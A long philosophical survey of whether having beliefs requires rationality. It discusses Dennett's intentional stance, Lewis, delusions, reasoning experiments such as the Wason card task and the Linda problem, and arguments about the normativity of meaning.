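Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, you would trace the effects of electrical currents through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopelessly laborious. From the design stance, you would assume that each part of the program works as designed and follow its instructions through. Dennett says the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to do this. That leaves the intentional stance, in which you treat the machine as a rational opponent.

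In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to predict a system's behaviour. First you decide to treat the system as a rational agent. Then you work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally you predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer, and you leave a knight where the computer could capture it but would then lose a rook a few moves later. You credit the computer with information about the position and the rules, and with the goals of winning and keeping its pieces. A rational player with that information and those goals would leave the knight alone, so you predict that the computer will too. "Rational" here means only "optimally designed for certain goals under certain constraints". The prediction can fail if the computer has a flaw, or if you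 are the weaker player and cannot find the best move yourself.

In 1971 Dennett was careful about what this shows. He did not claim that the computer really has beliefs. He claimed that we can predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it, and that it makes no difference to the prediction if we call them "Intentional whatnots" instead. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". His argument for the rationality requirement depends on this later claim:

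1. To predict behaviour from beliefs and desires, we work out what it would be rational to do given those beliefs and desires.
2. Without the assumption of rationality, a system with any given beliefs and desires might do anything, so ascribing them predicts nothing.
3. To have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great quantity.
4. Therefore, a system that departs too far from rationality has no beliefs or desires.

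Dennett defends the second premise with the example of a mouse that sees a cat on its left and cheese on its right. We predict that it will go right. But if the mouse could believe that there is a cat to the left, and that it had better not go left if there is, without concluding that it had better not go left, we could not rule out that it will do something "utterly stupid". The beliefs we ascribed to it would then give us no basis for predicting where it will go.

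He recognises that no actual creature is perfectly rational, and he tells us to start from perfect rationality and revise downwards. But he thinks the revisions eventually make the method unworkable. For example, a creature might follow a simple rule of inference when thinking about some subjects but not others. We could list the exceptions, but as the list grew, our predictions would become increasingly cumbersome. In the end we would give up the assumption of rationality and predict from the design stance. In his view, something like this already happens when an asylum attendant manipulates a patient who reliably does the opposite of what anyone suggests.

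Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, reply that to predict a person's behaviour we need only know how rational to expect them to be, or in what systematic way they are irrational. Everyday psychology includes predictions that do not depend on rationality, such as that people tend to blush when embarrassed.

We can test their reply on the chess computer. Suppose it registers where its opponent's bishop is and has the goal of protecting its queen, but never combines the two when the bishop is more than four squares away. An opponent who notices this flaw can predict that the computer will leave its queen under attack from a distant bishop. The prediction still depends on what information and goals the computer has. If it were trying to lose its queen, or had no information about where the bishop was, we would need a different explanation. So the opponent is predicting irrational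 behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires, or at least Dennett's "whatnots".

Dennett might answer that the opponent has moved to the design stance, since she has discovered something about the machine's design. But she still uses terms such as "information" and "goal", and the claim was that descriptions in such terms stop working where rationality fails. Here, only the practice of predicting the *best* move stopped working. Descriptions in terms of information and goals would stop working too if the machine's failures had no pattern, but that would be because they had no pattern, not because the machine fell short of the ideal.

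Dennett also asks us to imagine a population of poor chess players whose average game contains three illegal moves that neither player notices. We wouldn't conclude that they play a different game whose rules permit up to three illegal moves, because that would confuse the norm they follow with what they get away with. He argues that we likewise cannot allow for irrational believers by setting a permitted level of error. To predict how the poor players will behave, we have to stop talking about chess and talk about their tendencies to move pieces of wood.

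He seems to be right that the players' mistakes are not part of the rules of chess, but we can still describe those mistakes in chess terms. "He often castles when he is in check" is a useful prediction about a poor player. It describes an illegal move, and nobody could express it by mentioning only pieces of wood. The comparison suggests that we can describe and predict bad reasoning as bad reasoning, while still talking about beliefs and without pretending that the reasoning is good.

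With the third premise, Dennett moves from a method of prediction to a claim about what believers are. He makes a similar move in his 1971 discussion of evolution, where he says that natural selection would not preserve a system that produced mostly false beliefs, and that no such system would *deserve* to be called a belief system anyway. The first claim is about which creatures are likely to exist, and biologists could look for evidence against it. The second is about what to call them, and the evolutionary argument does not support it, because a creature that kept getting things wrong might die young and still have had beliefs.

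It is debatable whether predictability is the right test of belief. Dennett accepts that the intentional strategy works on clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants" the best way to ground. If a thermostat qualifies, then simple, orderly things pass the test more easily than complicated, confused ones, although the confused ones are far more like the people we had in mind when we began talking about beliefs. Dennett can exclude the thermostat by requiring that the strategy yield many predictions. He would find it harder to include a creature with rich but thoroughly disordered beliefs, because the only evidence he allows for beliefs is the success of a strategy that assumes they are in order.

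### Lewis's definition

Lewis does not need the idea that having beliefs consists in being interpretable. He relies on a theory of what the word "belief" means. Smithies and colleagues reconstruct his argument in some detail, and in outline it is this:

1. The meaning of a theoretical term comes from the role that its theory gives to the thing it names.
2. "Belief" and "desire" are theoretical terms of everyday psychology.
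3. In everyday psychology, beliefs and desires have roles that make anyone who has them at least minimally rational.
4. Therefore, it is true by definition that anyone with beliefs and desires is at least minimally rational.

Gluons illustrate the first premise. To be a gluon is to behave as particle physics describes gluons behaving, and there is nothing more to understanding the word. Lewis's common-sense theory of persons, which philosophers call folk psychology, defines "belief" in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, it consists of the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people are inclined to endorse, such as that people come to believe what they see and that they do what they think will get them what they want.

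Lewis requires little rationality for belief. He wrote that folk psychology credits us with only "a modicum of rationality", and that near-enough rationality can still be essential to having beliefs. His view is therefore compatible with most of the evidence that people reason badly, but it raises the question of how much rationality is enough. Cherniak (1981) made that question central to the subject in *Minimal Rationality*, where he complained that philosophers had accepted highly idealised conceptions of rationality rather uncritically. Lewis answers that folk psychology sets the threshold, so you must be rational enough for other people to predict and explain what you do in the ordinary way.

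He weakened the requirement in another way. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In every normal calculator of a certain model, a particular hardware state stores a certain number in register 17. In one defective calculator, the same state has unusual effects. Lewis thinks we would still rightly say that this calculator has that number in register 17, because this is what the state is in calculators of that model. Likewise, Karl may believe that he is a fool even if his state does not play that belief's usual role in him, provided that it does in most members of his kind. The requirement of rationality therefore applies to the kind on the whole, and an individual member can have beliefs that fit no rational pattern at all.

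The second premise moves from interpretation to belief. We use the platitudes of folk psychology to understand one another. If we think that someone wants to stay dry and believes it will rain, for example, we expect her to take an umbrella. Smithies and colleagues ask why we should treat such platitudes as part of the meaning of "belief" rather than as well-known facts about human beings. Not every platitude is part of a definition. Everyone knows that embarrassed people blush, but someone who never blushed could still be embarrassed.

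Lewis can answer the example of blushing, because on his view a state only has to fit the theory more or less, and no single platitude is indispensable. But someone might propose another definition by causal role, on which beliefs must have the right kind of causes and effects, such as arising from perception, lasting for a time and combining with desires to produce behaviour, but need not combine with desires in a sensible way. To rule this out, Lewis would have to show that the rational part of the role cannot be removed while the rest is kept, and his general theory of theoretical terms does not show this.

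Lewis gave reasons for thinking that "belief" was a theoretical term. He took from Sellars a myth in which people invented beliefs to explain behaviour, as physicists postulated gluons. The story is false, but Lewis adopted the working hypothesis that our mental words mean just what they would mean if it were true. His evidence was that platitudes about the mind seem true by definition, and that many philosophers had found behaviourism plausible. Behaviourists such as the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle analysed mental words in terms of what people are disposed to do, and in *Reduction of Mind* Lewis calls himself an ex-Rylean who kept some part of Ryle's legacy.

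Smithies and colleagues think the myth leaves out how we know our own minds. Each of us knows what it is like to feel convinced of something, and we can know this without a theory of behaviour. They ask us to imagine a patient who feels utterly convinced of something, although the feeling has no basis in evidence and no sensible effect on what he says, infers or does. They then extend the disorder to all his beliefs, and finally to his whole species. If these creatures still have beliefs, Lewis's requirement fails even in its weakened form, because their species has no normal members in whom those states play the usual role.

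The example is coherent if a feeling of conviction is enough for belief, which Lewis would dispute. He could also ask what makes the feeling a conviction that a shop is open rather than closed, given that it leads to nothing that has to do with shops. Smithies and colleagues suggest that the character of the experience may help to determine its content, perhaps together with causal relations to the person's surroundings, but they leave the theory for later work. Their case also does little to help anyone who wants a neutral description in causal or functional terms, because these imaginary believers lack most of the causes and effects that such a description would mention. A species with orderly but unreasonable habits of inference would be a better test. Its beliefs would have plenty of typical causes and effects, and we could ask whether their being unreasonable was any reason to deny that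 they were beliefs.

### What would change without the assumption?

The philosopher Richard Dub traces Dennett's assumption of rationality to his two teachers, Quine at Harvard and Ryle at Oxford. He argues that neither source supports it.

The argument from Quine starts from the problem that we can infer what a person believes from his behaviour only if we know what he wants, and vice versa. A man's standing under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and that he wants to stay dry only if he believes it is raining. Without some constraint, we could just as well say that he wants to get wet, knows that he would get wet by stepping out, and irrationally stays where he is. Quine, Davidson, Lewis and Dennett excluded such interpretations by requiring that an interpretation make the person rational.

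Dub accepts that we should reject the silly interpretation, but he thinks ordinary scientific standards are enough to exclude it. The hypothesis "He wants to get wet and irrationally stays under the tree" predicts almost nothing about what the man will say or do next, whereas "He wants to stay dry" predicts that he will put up an umbrella if he has one and leave when the rain stops. We prefer the second hypothesis because it predicts more. The hypothesis that someone is rational will usually be preferable for this reason, but if a person's errors follow a pattern, a theory that describes the pattern may predict even better, and then we should accept that theory. Dub compares the assumption of rationality to a rule that physicists must always posit something with a negative charge. Physicists found negatively charged particles without needing such a rule, and it would only make it harder for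 them to accept a better theory if one appeared.

The argument from Ryle concerns the meanings of mental words. Dennett pointed out in his first book that nobody needs to explain why a conception led to a pregnancy, since an event counts as a conception only if it leads to a pregnancy. He thought intentions were similar, so that if someone intends to leave the room, there is no further question why she walks to the door instead of opening her mouth or raising her arm. This is close to Lewis's argument, and Dub's reply applies to both. Even if everyday words carry such implications, scientists regularly adjust everyday words when this helps them explain things. Dennett himself introduced a technical notion of "opinion" as a reform of the ordinary concept of belief. To Dub, arguing over whether an irrational intention is really an intention sounds much like arguing over whether a wrap is a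 sandwich.

Lewis would object that if we let scientific discoveries alter the theory that defines "belief", we change the subject. Sometimes we do, but that matters only if the new subject leaves out something we wanted to explain. If a reformed notion of belief still helps to explain why the man is under the tree, and also explains the mistakes we had to treat as exceptions under the old notion, we seem to lose only the claim that believers are rational by definition.

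Dub concludes that Dennett could drop the assumption and keep nearly everything else. He could still hold that people pursue goals and respond to reasons, that we can make sense of beliefs only in groups, and that no purely physical vocabulary could replace talk of them. He could even hold that people are mostly rational and cite natural selection as evidence, but this would be an empirical finding that further evidence could overturn. Theorists would also be freer to propose new kinds of mental state that do not behave as rational beliefs should.

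Davidson could not give up the assumption so easily. As Yoo explains, he used the normative element in attributions of attitudes to argue that no science could explain the mind in physical terms or discover strict laws of thought and behaviour. If the rationality of believers were an ordinary empirical finding, like the charge of the electron, that argument would lose its main support.

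## Do irrational beliefs and choices refute the rationality requirement?

Psychologists have documented in detail that people reason badly, yet people plainly have beliefs. Anyone who holds that only largely rational creatures have beliefs must therefore say that bad reasoners are still rational enough to have them. How convincing this reply is depends on the kind of error in each case and on whether anyone can say how much rationality is enough.

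### Four cards and a bank teller

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason described a puzzle that most people get wrong. In one version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, B, 2 and 3. The subject has to say which cards to turn over to test the statement "If a card has an A on one side, it has an even number on the other." The answer is the A and the 3. An odd number behind the A would make the statement false, and so would an A behind the 3. Nothing behind the B or the 2 could make it false.

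In *A theoretical analysis of insight into a reasoning task* (1970), Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason pooled the choices of 128 people who had tried versions of this puzzle. Only 4% chose the right pair. Another 46% chose the pair corresponding to the A and the 2, and 33% chose only the card corresponding to the A.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found an equally basic error about probability. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they reported that 85% of 142 students chose the second option. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Smithies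 and colleagues call both findings extremely robust and note that psychologists have replicated them many times.

People solve the card puzzle much more often when the task is to catch cheats, and they make fewer mistakes about probability when asked about frequencies, such as how many women out of a hundred fit a description. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby explain this by saying that our reasoning depends on specialised mechanisms, which are reliable in the conditions in which they evolved. Kahneman and Tversky, by contrast, thought that people make the Linda error because they judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a stereotype.

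Smithies and colleagues point out that both camps think people reason well in some respects and badly in others, and that hardly any current researcher blames all the errors on tiredness, inattention or lack of time. The errors are too systematic for that, so some must come from how people reason even under good conditions.

These results refute the claim that only perfectly rational creatures have beliefs. Lewis rejected that claim, and his requirement is much weaker. Davidson's followers can add that psychologists could not have found the errors without assuming that the students were largely coherent, and here they seem to be right. If a student took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, her answer was not a mistake about probability. To call it a mistake, the experimenters have to assume that she understood the words, wanted to answer correctly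 and gave the answer she believed. The students failed at one unfamiliar problem but were sensible about nearly everything else.

Smithies and colleagues raise a different difficulty for Lewis. His definition of "belief" relies on common sense, but the results surprised people, which suggests that the common-sense view overstates how rational we are. If belief required that much rationality, we might all lack beliefs. Lewis can reply that our states need to fit the common-sense theory only nearly enough. We would then still have beliefs, but it would be harder to say what would not be near enough.

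### Explaining actions by bad reasoning

Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, argues that we can explain what people do by their bad reasoning, without first finding something good about that reasoning. He opposes what he calls the rationality requirement, the view that whenever we explain an action by beliefs and desires, we must make the agent out to be "as rational as possible". This requirement concerns explanation, whereas the one in the last section concerned having beliefs at all. The two are connected because if an explanation that ascribes unreasonable beliefs to someone is true, she has those beliefs.

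His first case is the card puzzle. He suggests that people who choose only the A use *modus ponens*, which takes us from "if A, then C" and "A" to "C", but neglect *modus tollens*, which takes us from "if A, then C" and "not C" to "not A". This explains why they turn over the A but leave the 3 alone. (Grüne-Yanoff writes that few people checked whether the 3 had a B on the back, but the point of turning it over is to see whether it has an A.) He allows that someone might find an excuse for neglecting *modus tollens*, but we accept the explanation without waiting for one.

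This explains only why some people chose the A alone, and in Johnson-Laird and Wason's figures more people chose both the A and the even number. Perhaps those people also affirmed the consequent, fallaciously inferring "A" from "if A, then C" and "C". Or perhaps they hardly reasoned at all and just picked the cards that the statement mentions. Psychologists can test these hypotheses by changing the wording and seeing which cards people choose. As Grüne-Yanoff wants to show, they don't need to prefer the hypothesis that makes people look most rational.

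His second case is wishful thinking. Suppose Ana stands across the street from the shop, sees that its lights are off, and says that they are on. This is baffling until we learn that she thinks unlit windows mean that the shop is closed, and that she dreads finding it closed. We can then explain what she says by a general rule:

1. She believes that if *p*, then *q*.
2. She wants *q* to be false.
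3. So she comes to believe that *p* is false.

Here *p* is that the lights are off and *q* is that the shop is closed. No theory of good reasoning permits this step from a desire to a belief. Anyone who reasons like this will often deny obvious facts and be easy to exploit. Yet the rule makes sense of what Ana says, and it predicts that she will deny other signs that the shop is closed. I think this is the best of the three cases because the explanation succeeds by mentioning the fault in her reasoning.

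His third case comes from a historical study of infant feeding in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Mothers in the same village mostly fed their babies the same way, but the share of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths differed in proportion. These customs predated the sixteenth century. Villagers could presumably have noticed that more babies died in some places than in others, but they kept to the local custom. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that most mothers simply copied their neighbours, by a rule that goes from "the relevant people do this" to "I intend to do this". He grants that a few had better reasons. One woman who moved to Bavaria from northern Germany was condemned and threatened when she breastfed, so giving in may have been rational for her.

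This case is less persuasive, because we can't tell from village statistics what a mother was thinking. She may have believed that other food was better for her baby because her own mother and all her neighbours said so. That would be a false belief based on the kind of evidence people ordinarily rely on, and Davidson never denied that reasonable people have such beliefs.

### Does a ban on contradictions bring rationality back?

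Grüne-Yanoff proposes replacing the rationality requirement with an intelligibility requirement. An explanation must show how the agent got from her beliefs, desires and other attitudes to her intention by a "well-behaved" rule of inference. Such a rule must start only from attitudes we ascribe to the agent and end in what we want to explain. It must be general, since a rule that applied to only one occasion would explain nothing. It must also not be "explosive", meaning that it would let us derive every conclusion.

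He illustrates explosion with "tonk", an invented logical word. You may infer "*p* tonk *q*" from "*p*", and "*q*" from "*p* tonk *q*". Someone who reasoned with "tonk" could therefore infer "the moon is made of cheese", or anything else, from "the shop is open". If we ascribed these rules to Ana, our theory would fit whatever she did, so it wouldn't explain her behaviour.

Grüne-Yanoff also says that it is meaningless to ascribe to someone the belief that A and the belief that not-A at the same time. This looks like a requirement of consistency, which is a large part of what Davidson meant by rationality. If every explanation has to respect this requirement, then explanation still requires some rationality.

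But the intelligibility requirement doesn't need this ban. We should reject a theory on which Ana both believes and *doesn't* believe that the shop is open, because the theory contradicts itself. However, a theory can consistently attribute contradictory beliefs to Ana, such as the belief that the shop is open and the belief that it is closed. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if we also assumed that Ana draws every classical conclusion from her beliefs, the theory would imply that she believes everything. But Grüne-Yanoff has just explained the card puzzle by assuming that people don't reason classically. We could suppose, for example, that Ana relies on one belief when she plans her shopping and on the other when she gossips about the shopkeeper, and never puts them together. This hypothesis is definite and predicts different behaviour in different settings.

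Grüne-Yanoff's own rule for wishful thinking can also produce contradictory beliefs. Suppose Ana does not want to go out in the rain. She believes that if the shop is open, she will have to go out in the rain to get there, and that if it is not open, she will have to go out in the rain to another one. By the rule, she comes to believe both that the shop is not open and that it is not the case that the shop is not open. Grüne-Yanoff must either restrict the rule or drop the ban on contradictory beliefs, and he seems to lose nothing by dropping the ban.

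Grüne-Yanoff denies that reasoning by any regular rule is already a small degree of rationality, as a defender of the requirement might claim. He says that someone who regularly affirms the consequent is no better by any norm of reasoning than someone who follows no rule. The rule-follower is easier to explain, but that is an advantage for the person explaining her. His example isn't ideal, because affirming the consequent is often a decent way to guess. If open shops have their lights on, lights are some evidence that a shop is open. But he is right that something can be regular without being rational, as the tides are.

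### Delusions

Delusions can last for years, whereas the card puzzle and the Linda problem take a few minutes. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, typically a spouse or relative. People with Cotard delusion say that they are dead, and some still say so while admitting that their heart is beating.

In *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2010), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti uses such cases against the rationality requirement. Smithies and colleagues set out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

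1. Delusions are beliefs.
2. If delusions are beliefs, they violate even minimal standards of rationality.
3. All beliefs are at least minimally rational.

Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reject the first claim. They think patients imagine these things and mistake their imagining for believing. But delusions often behave like beliefs. Patients assert them with apparent sincerity, cite their own experiences as evidence, and sometimes become upset with the supposed impostor or attack them. Some also draw conclusions from their delusions. One patient with Cotard delusion, visiting South Africa, reasoned that since it was hot and he was dead, he must be in hell.

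One could reject the second claim by saying that patients respond reasonably to very strange experiences. On one proposal, a man with Capgras delusion still recognises his wife's face but no longer feels the usual warmth on seeing it. An impostor would explain this, but a brain injury is a far more probable explanation. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also lack the feeling but do not become deluded. So the strange experience does not seem to be enough to produce the delusion, and many researchers think that deluded patients also have a problem evaluating their beliefs.

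Bortolotti rejects the third claim, arguing that people ascribe delusions and use them to explain and predict behaviour just as they do with rational beliefs. Smithies and colleagues also reject the requirement, but they don't think this argument defeats it. Bortolotti says that beliefs are related to other beliefs, respond to evidence and show up in behaviour. They reply that not just any relations and responses will do, so she must mean at least minimally rational ones. And if delusions differ only in degree from superstition and prejudice, as she says, then a standard of minimal rationality low enough to count everyday irrational beliefs as beliefs may count delusions too.

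The second part of this reply is better than the first. Some causal relations are regular but unreasonable, like Ana's wishful thinking, so Bortolotti could require a belief to respond to evidence in some regular way without requiring the response to be a good one. But actual patients are coherent in most respects. The psychologists Tony Stone and Andy Young describe a typical patient as having "an island of irrationality within a sea of rationality".

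It therefore matters whether the requirement applies to each belief or to the person as a whole. Some people with Capgras delusion show no concern for the missing spouse and live contentedly with the "impostor". Their delusion has little effect beyond what they say. If such delusions are beliefs, a single belief can lack almost everything that would make it reasonable. The same patients can still meet a requirement on the whole person, because they cook dinner and answer the telephone as sensibly as anyone.

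### Wrong change and unproved theorems

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981), Stephen Stich describes a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him a quarter, and the boy hands back 11 cents instead of 13. Most of us would explain this by what the boy believes. Perhaps he thinks that 25 minus 12 is 11, or has mistaken one coin for another. Stich argues that Dennett cannot easily accept such explanations. If ascribing beliefs to the boy means treating him as ideally rational, we can no longer ascribe them when he makes a mistake. If Dennett requires less than ideal rationality, he needs to say how much less.

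Dennett accepted some of this. In a passage that Grüne-Yanoff quotes, he says that when people aren't rational, "the cases defy description in ordinary terms of belief and desire". He may be right that nothing settles exactly which false belief the boy has, but we can often find out more by watching him serve the next customer or asking him to do the sum aloud.

Cherniak tries to say how much rationality is enough, starting from the fact that thinkers have limited time and memory. Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the accepted axioms of arithmetic. Many people have badly wanted to find out and failed, but nobody takes their failure to show that they don't believe the axioms. Even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy could not draw every useful conclusion from its beliefs. Trying to do so would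 also be foolish, since it would leave no time for anything else.

Cherniak's minimal condition is that a person with certain beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would satisfy her desires if her beliefs were true. She must also not attempt too many actions that would not satisfy them. Without this second requirement, a creature that moved at random would eventually appear to have any desire we might attribute to it. She must also make some of the useful inferences from her beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies among them.

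He argues for this by elimination. No finite creature could meet an ideal condition, and with no condition at all, we could predict nothing by ascribing beliefs, as Dennett also held. That leaves a minimal condition. But the chess computer that failed to account for distant bishops was predictable because its errors followed a pattern, and Ana's wishful thinking is predictable for the same reason.

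Cherniak's condition on action has some merit, however. Suppose Ana always did whatever she believed would *prevent* her from getting milk. We would conclude that she wanted to avoid milk, unless something else showed that she wanted it, such as disappointment when she came home without any. In Grüne-Yanoff's cases, people form a belief or an intention badly but then act on it in the usual way. It seems easier to make sense of a creature whose beliefs are thoroughly unreasonable than of one whose actions never suit its beliefs and desires.

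The appeal to limited resources works well for Goldbach's conjecture but less well for the card puzzle, which takes only a moment's thought about each card. Grüne-Yanoff says most of us can see the mistake after brief reflection. Cherniak can answer that even an easy inference is harder when someone hasn't brought its premises to mind together. A person who never wonders what is behind the 3 has not considered the statement and the card together. This also helps explain how ordinary people come to have contradictory beliefs, since we tend to recall different beliefs in different situations.

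### Joy, modules and slime moulds

Some mental states produce behaviour without seeming to give the person a reason for it. A woman who gets good news may jump for joy. Her jumping depends on what she has just learned, but she need not think that it will achieve anything, and it involves no reasoning, good or bad.

Philosophers call such actions arational, and Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, uses them to argue that psychologists can ascribe thoughts without making people look rational. In his summary of the chapter, Rey says the view he opposes implies that we cannot settle whether someone thinks that fish sleep without judging her goodness or rationality. We need no such judgement to find out whether fish do sleep. Cohen's *Introduction* to the book containing the chapter lists several of Rey's complaints, including that theories of this kind don't adequately account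 for the parts of our mental lives that rational norms do not seem to govern, and that even where such norms apply, these theories explain the mind only superficially.

Jumping for joy does not refute a requirement on the whole person, since the woman who jumps may otherwise be sensible. Rey's other examples pose a more serious challenge. He holds that much of the mind consists of modules, specialised systems that work without using the rest of our beliefs. In a familiar visual illusion, for example, two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with arrow tails, look unequal even after you have measured them. Your visual system continues to represent them as unequal despite what you have learned.

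Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, a dissertation that Rey supervised, develops the argument with a much less rational module, modelled on Freud's "id", the part of the mind concerned with wishes. In its simplest operation, a wish for something leads the module to represent the wish as fulfilled. Gibson argues that a science of the mind could coherently include such a module, without claiming that Freud was right. This would be impossible if anything with thoughts and wishes were, by definition, largely rational.

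The natural reply is that the requirement applies to persons and not to their parts. Gibson argues against this reply, but even if we accept it, the requirement would cover only beliefs and desires, which are only some of the states that have content. If a visual system can represent two lines as unequal without being rational, then representing something does not require rationality.

In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (2011), Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman gave the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled organism with no brain, choices between foods. Some foods were richer than others, and some were in the light, which the slime mould avoids. Its preferences were transitive, meaning that if it preferred one option to a second and the second to a third, it also preferred the first to the third. But when they added a third, inferior option to a pair, the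 slime mould became more likely to choose one of the original two over the other. An agent that gave each option a fixed value would not do this. Latty and Beekman concluded that the slime mould values options by comparing them with whatever else is available.

The slime mould experiment cannot refute Davidson on its own, because he would have denied that a slime mould has preferences. It does show that researchers can discover and describe exactly how an organism chooses even when its choices break a standard rule of consistency. Human preferences raise the same issue. Davidson thought we can make no sense of someone who prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. Grüne-Yanoff replies that Thomas Schwartz worked out in 1972 how choices could depend systematically on intransitive preferences.

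### Hidden dispositions and untestable replies

Wedgwood (2007), in *Normativism defended*, replies to Rey that to have a concept, someone must be disposed to conform to certain basic requirements of rationality, but that other factors can stop the disposition from showing. A glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it would survive a fall. Similarly, Ana may be disposed to believe what she sees, although her dread of a closed shop interferes when she looks at its windows.

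This reply suits wishful thinking well, because we can say what the interfering factor is. The card puzzle also gives it some support, since people who see their mistake when someone explains it presumably had some ability to reason correctly all along. The reply is harder to apply to delusions that persist for years despite patient explanation. We could say that the brain damage is interfering with the disposition, but we could equally say that it has destroyed the disposition, and we would need a way to tell which is true.

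We can test the glass by taking it out of the foam and dropping it. We can test Ana similarly by opening another shop next door, so that she no longer minds whether the first one is closed. If she then admits that its lights are off, Wedgwood's explanation gains support. If she still denies it, he has to find another interfering factor or give up the claim that she has the disposition. His reply becomes untestable when the only evidence of interference is that she reasoned badly.

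Cherniak's reply faces the same danger. He says we have an empirical theory of which inferences people find hard, and we can use it to decide which failures to excuse. This works if we can measure difficulty independently, for example by how long people take when they succeed. If an inference counts as too hard whenever someone fails to make it, no failure could show that anyone was less than minimally rational.

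A theorist can also make apparently inconsistent choices consistent by redescribing the options. If food beside a worse alternative counts as a different option from the same food on its own, the slime mould's choices were consistent. Sometimes a redescription is right. Someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake may want to avoid looking greedy, and we can check this by seeing what she takes when nobody is watching. But if we may redescribe the options after every odd choice, we can make any sequence of choices consistent.

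The reply that people are coherent *on the whole* also needs a limit on how incoherent a believer can be. Smithies and colleagues accept that this limit may be vague and vary with context, but they say the requirement risks becoming vacuous without one. If defenders lower the standard each time psychologists find a new kind of error, "rational enough to have beliefs" will come to mean "has beliefs". Defenders could avoid this by describing in advance a creature that would fall below the standard even though it had states with many of the typical causes and effects of beliefs. Then we could at least argue about whether they were right to exclude it.

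Cherniak thinks minimal rationality is so central to any theory of belief that we could not give it up just because of a few apparent exceptions. Scientists sometimes protect a central principle in this way. This is reasonable while the principle helps them explain things, but only until someone has a better theory. To explain why Ana denies that the lights are off, we need to know how her wishes affect her beliefs, and we cannot learn that by assuming she is minimally rational.

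## Does having a thought with content imply an "ought"?

*Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, by McHugh and Whiting, separates two claims. The first is that a state must satisfy certain norms to some degree to be a belief at all, and widespread irrationality might count against that. The second, which they call normativism, is only that beliefs are by their nature *subject* to norms. Evidence that people reason badly cannot show that no norms apply to their reasoning, because a creature could be subject to norms and violate nearly all of them, just as a driver who breaks a speed limit is still subject to it. Normativism therefore needs its own arguments.

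### What Ana should say about 68 + 57

Suppose Ana has never added a number larger than 56. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers "125". In his book on Wittgenstein (1982), Kripke imagines a sceptic who tells such a person that she ought to have answered "5", because she has always meant *quaddition* by "+". Quaddition gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. All Ana's past sums fit both hypotheses, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant addition.

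A natural reply is that Ana was disposed to say "125" all along. Kripke objects that this tells us what she *would* say, whereas a fact about what she means should tell us what she *ought* to say. He also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes. If Ana tends to forget to carry, and what she means by "+" is whatever function her answers fit, then the answers she gets by forgetting to carry count as correct, because she means a function other than addition.

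The objection from mistakes is serious, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it doesn't seem to have much to do with an "ought". It requires that a theory of meaning leave room for false answers. A principled way to count Ana's forgetful answers as false would meet the objection without mentioning what Ana ought to do. The sceptic would still ask why that principle is the right one, but he could ask the same about a principle that uses "ought". So the claim that meaning something commits anyone to an "ought" needs a separate argument.

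### From "correct" to "ought"

Paul Boghossian supplied the best-known argument in 1989. It is short enough to give in full:

1. "Green" means *green* for Ana.
2. So it is correct for Ana to apply "green" to a thing if and only if that thing is green.
3. So Ana ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if that thing is green.

Applying the word means saying that something is green, so asking whether it is green doesn't count. Even with this definition, the conclusion is too strong, because it would require Ana to spend her life calling leaves green. Normativists have proposed several revisions, which are easier to compare in the case of belief, discussed below.

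More importantly, line 2 may not imply any "ought". As with beliefs, "correct" may mean only "true", in which case line 2 just sorts Ana's possible remarks into true ones and false ones. That doesn't imply that she ought to make the true ones, just as sorting apples by weight doesn't imply that she ought to buy the heavy ones. The argument therefore has a gap on this reading, and if "correct" means more than "true", line 2 is no longer a truism.

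Normativists reply that "correct" does mean more, and some borrow a distinction from Gideon Rosen. Suppose a pianist plays the right notes of the Moonlight Sonata. When we call her performance correct, we are saying that it has whatever feature makes performances of that piece correct, which is different from just listing the notes she played. Likewise, truth might be the feature that makes a use of "green" correct, while its being correct is a further, normative fact. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, two critics of normativism, ask in reply whether a theory of meaning needs this further fact. Both notions of correctness sort Ana's remarks in the same way. Unless a normativist can name something about meaning that the plain notion leaves unexplained, Glüer and Wikforss seem to have the stronger argument.

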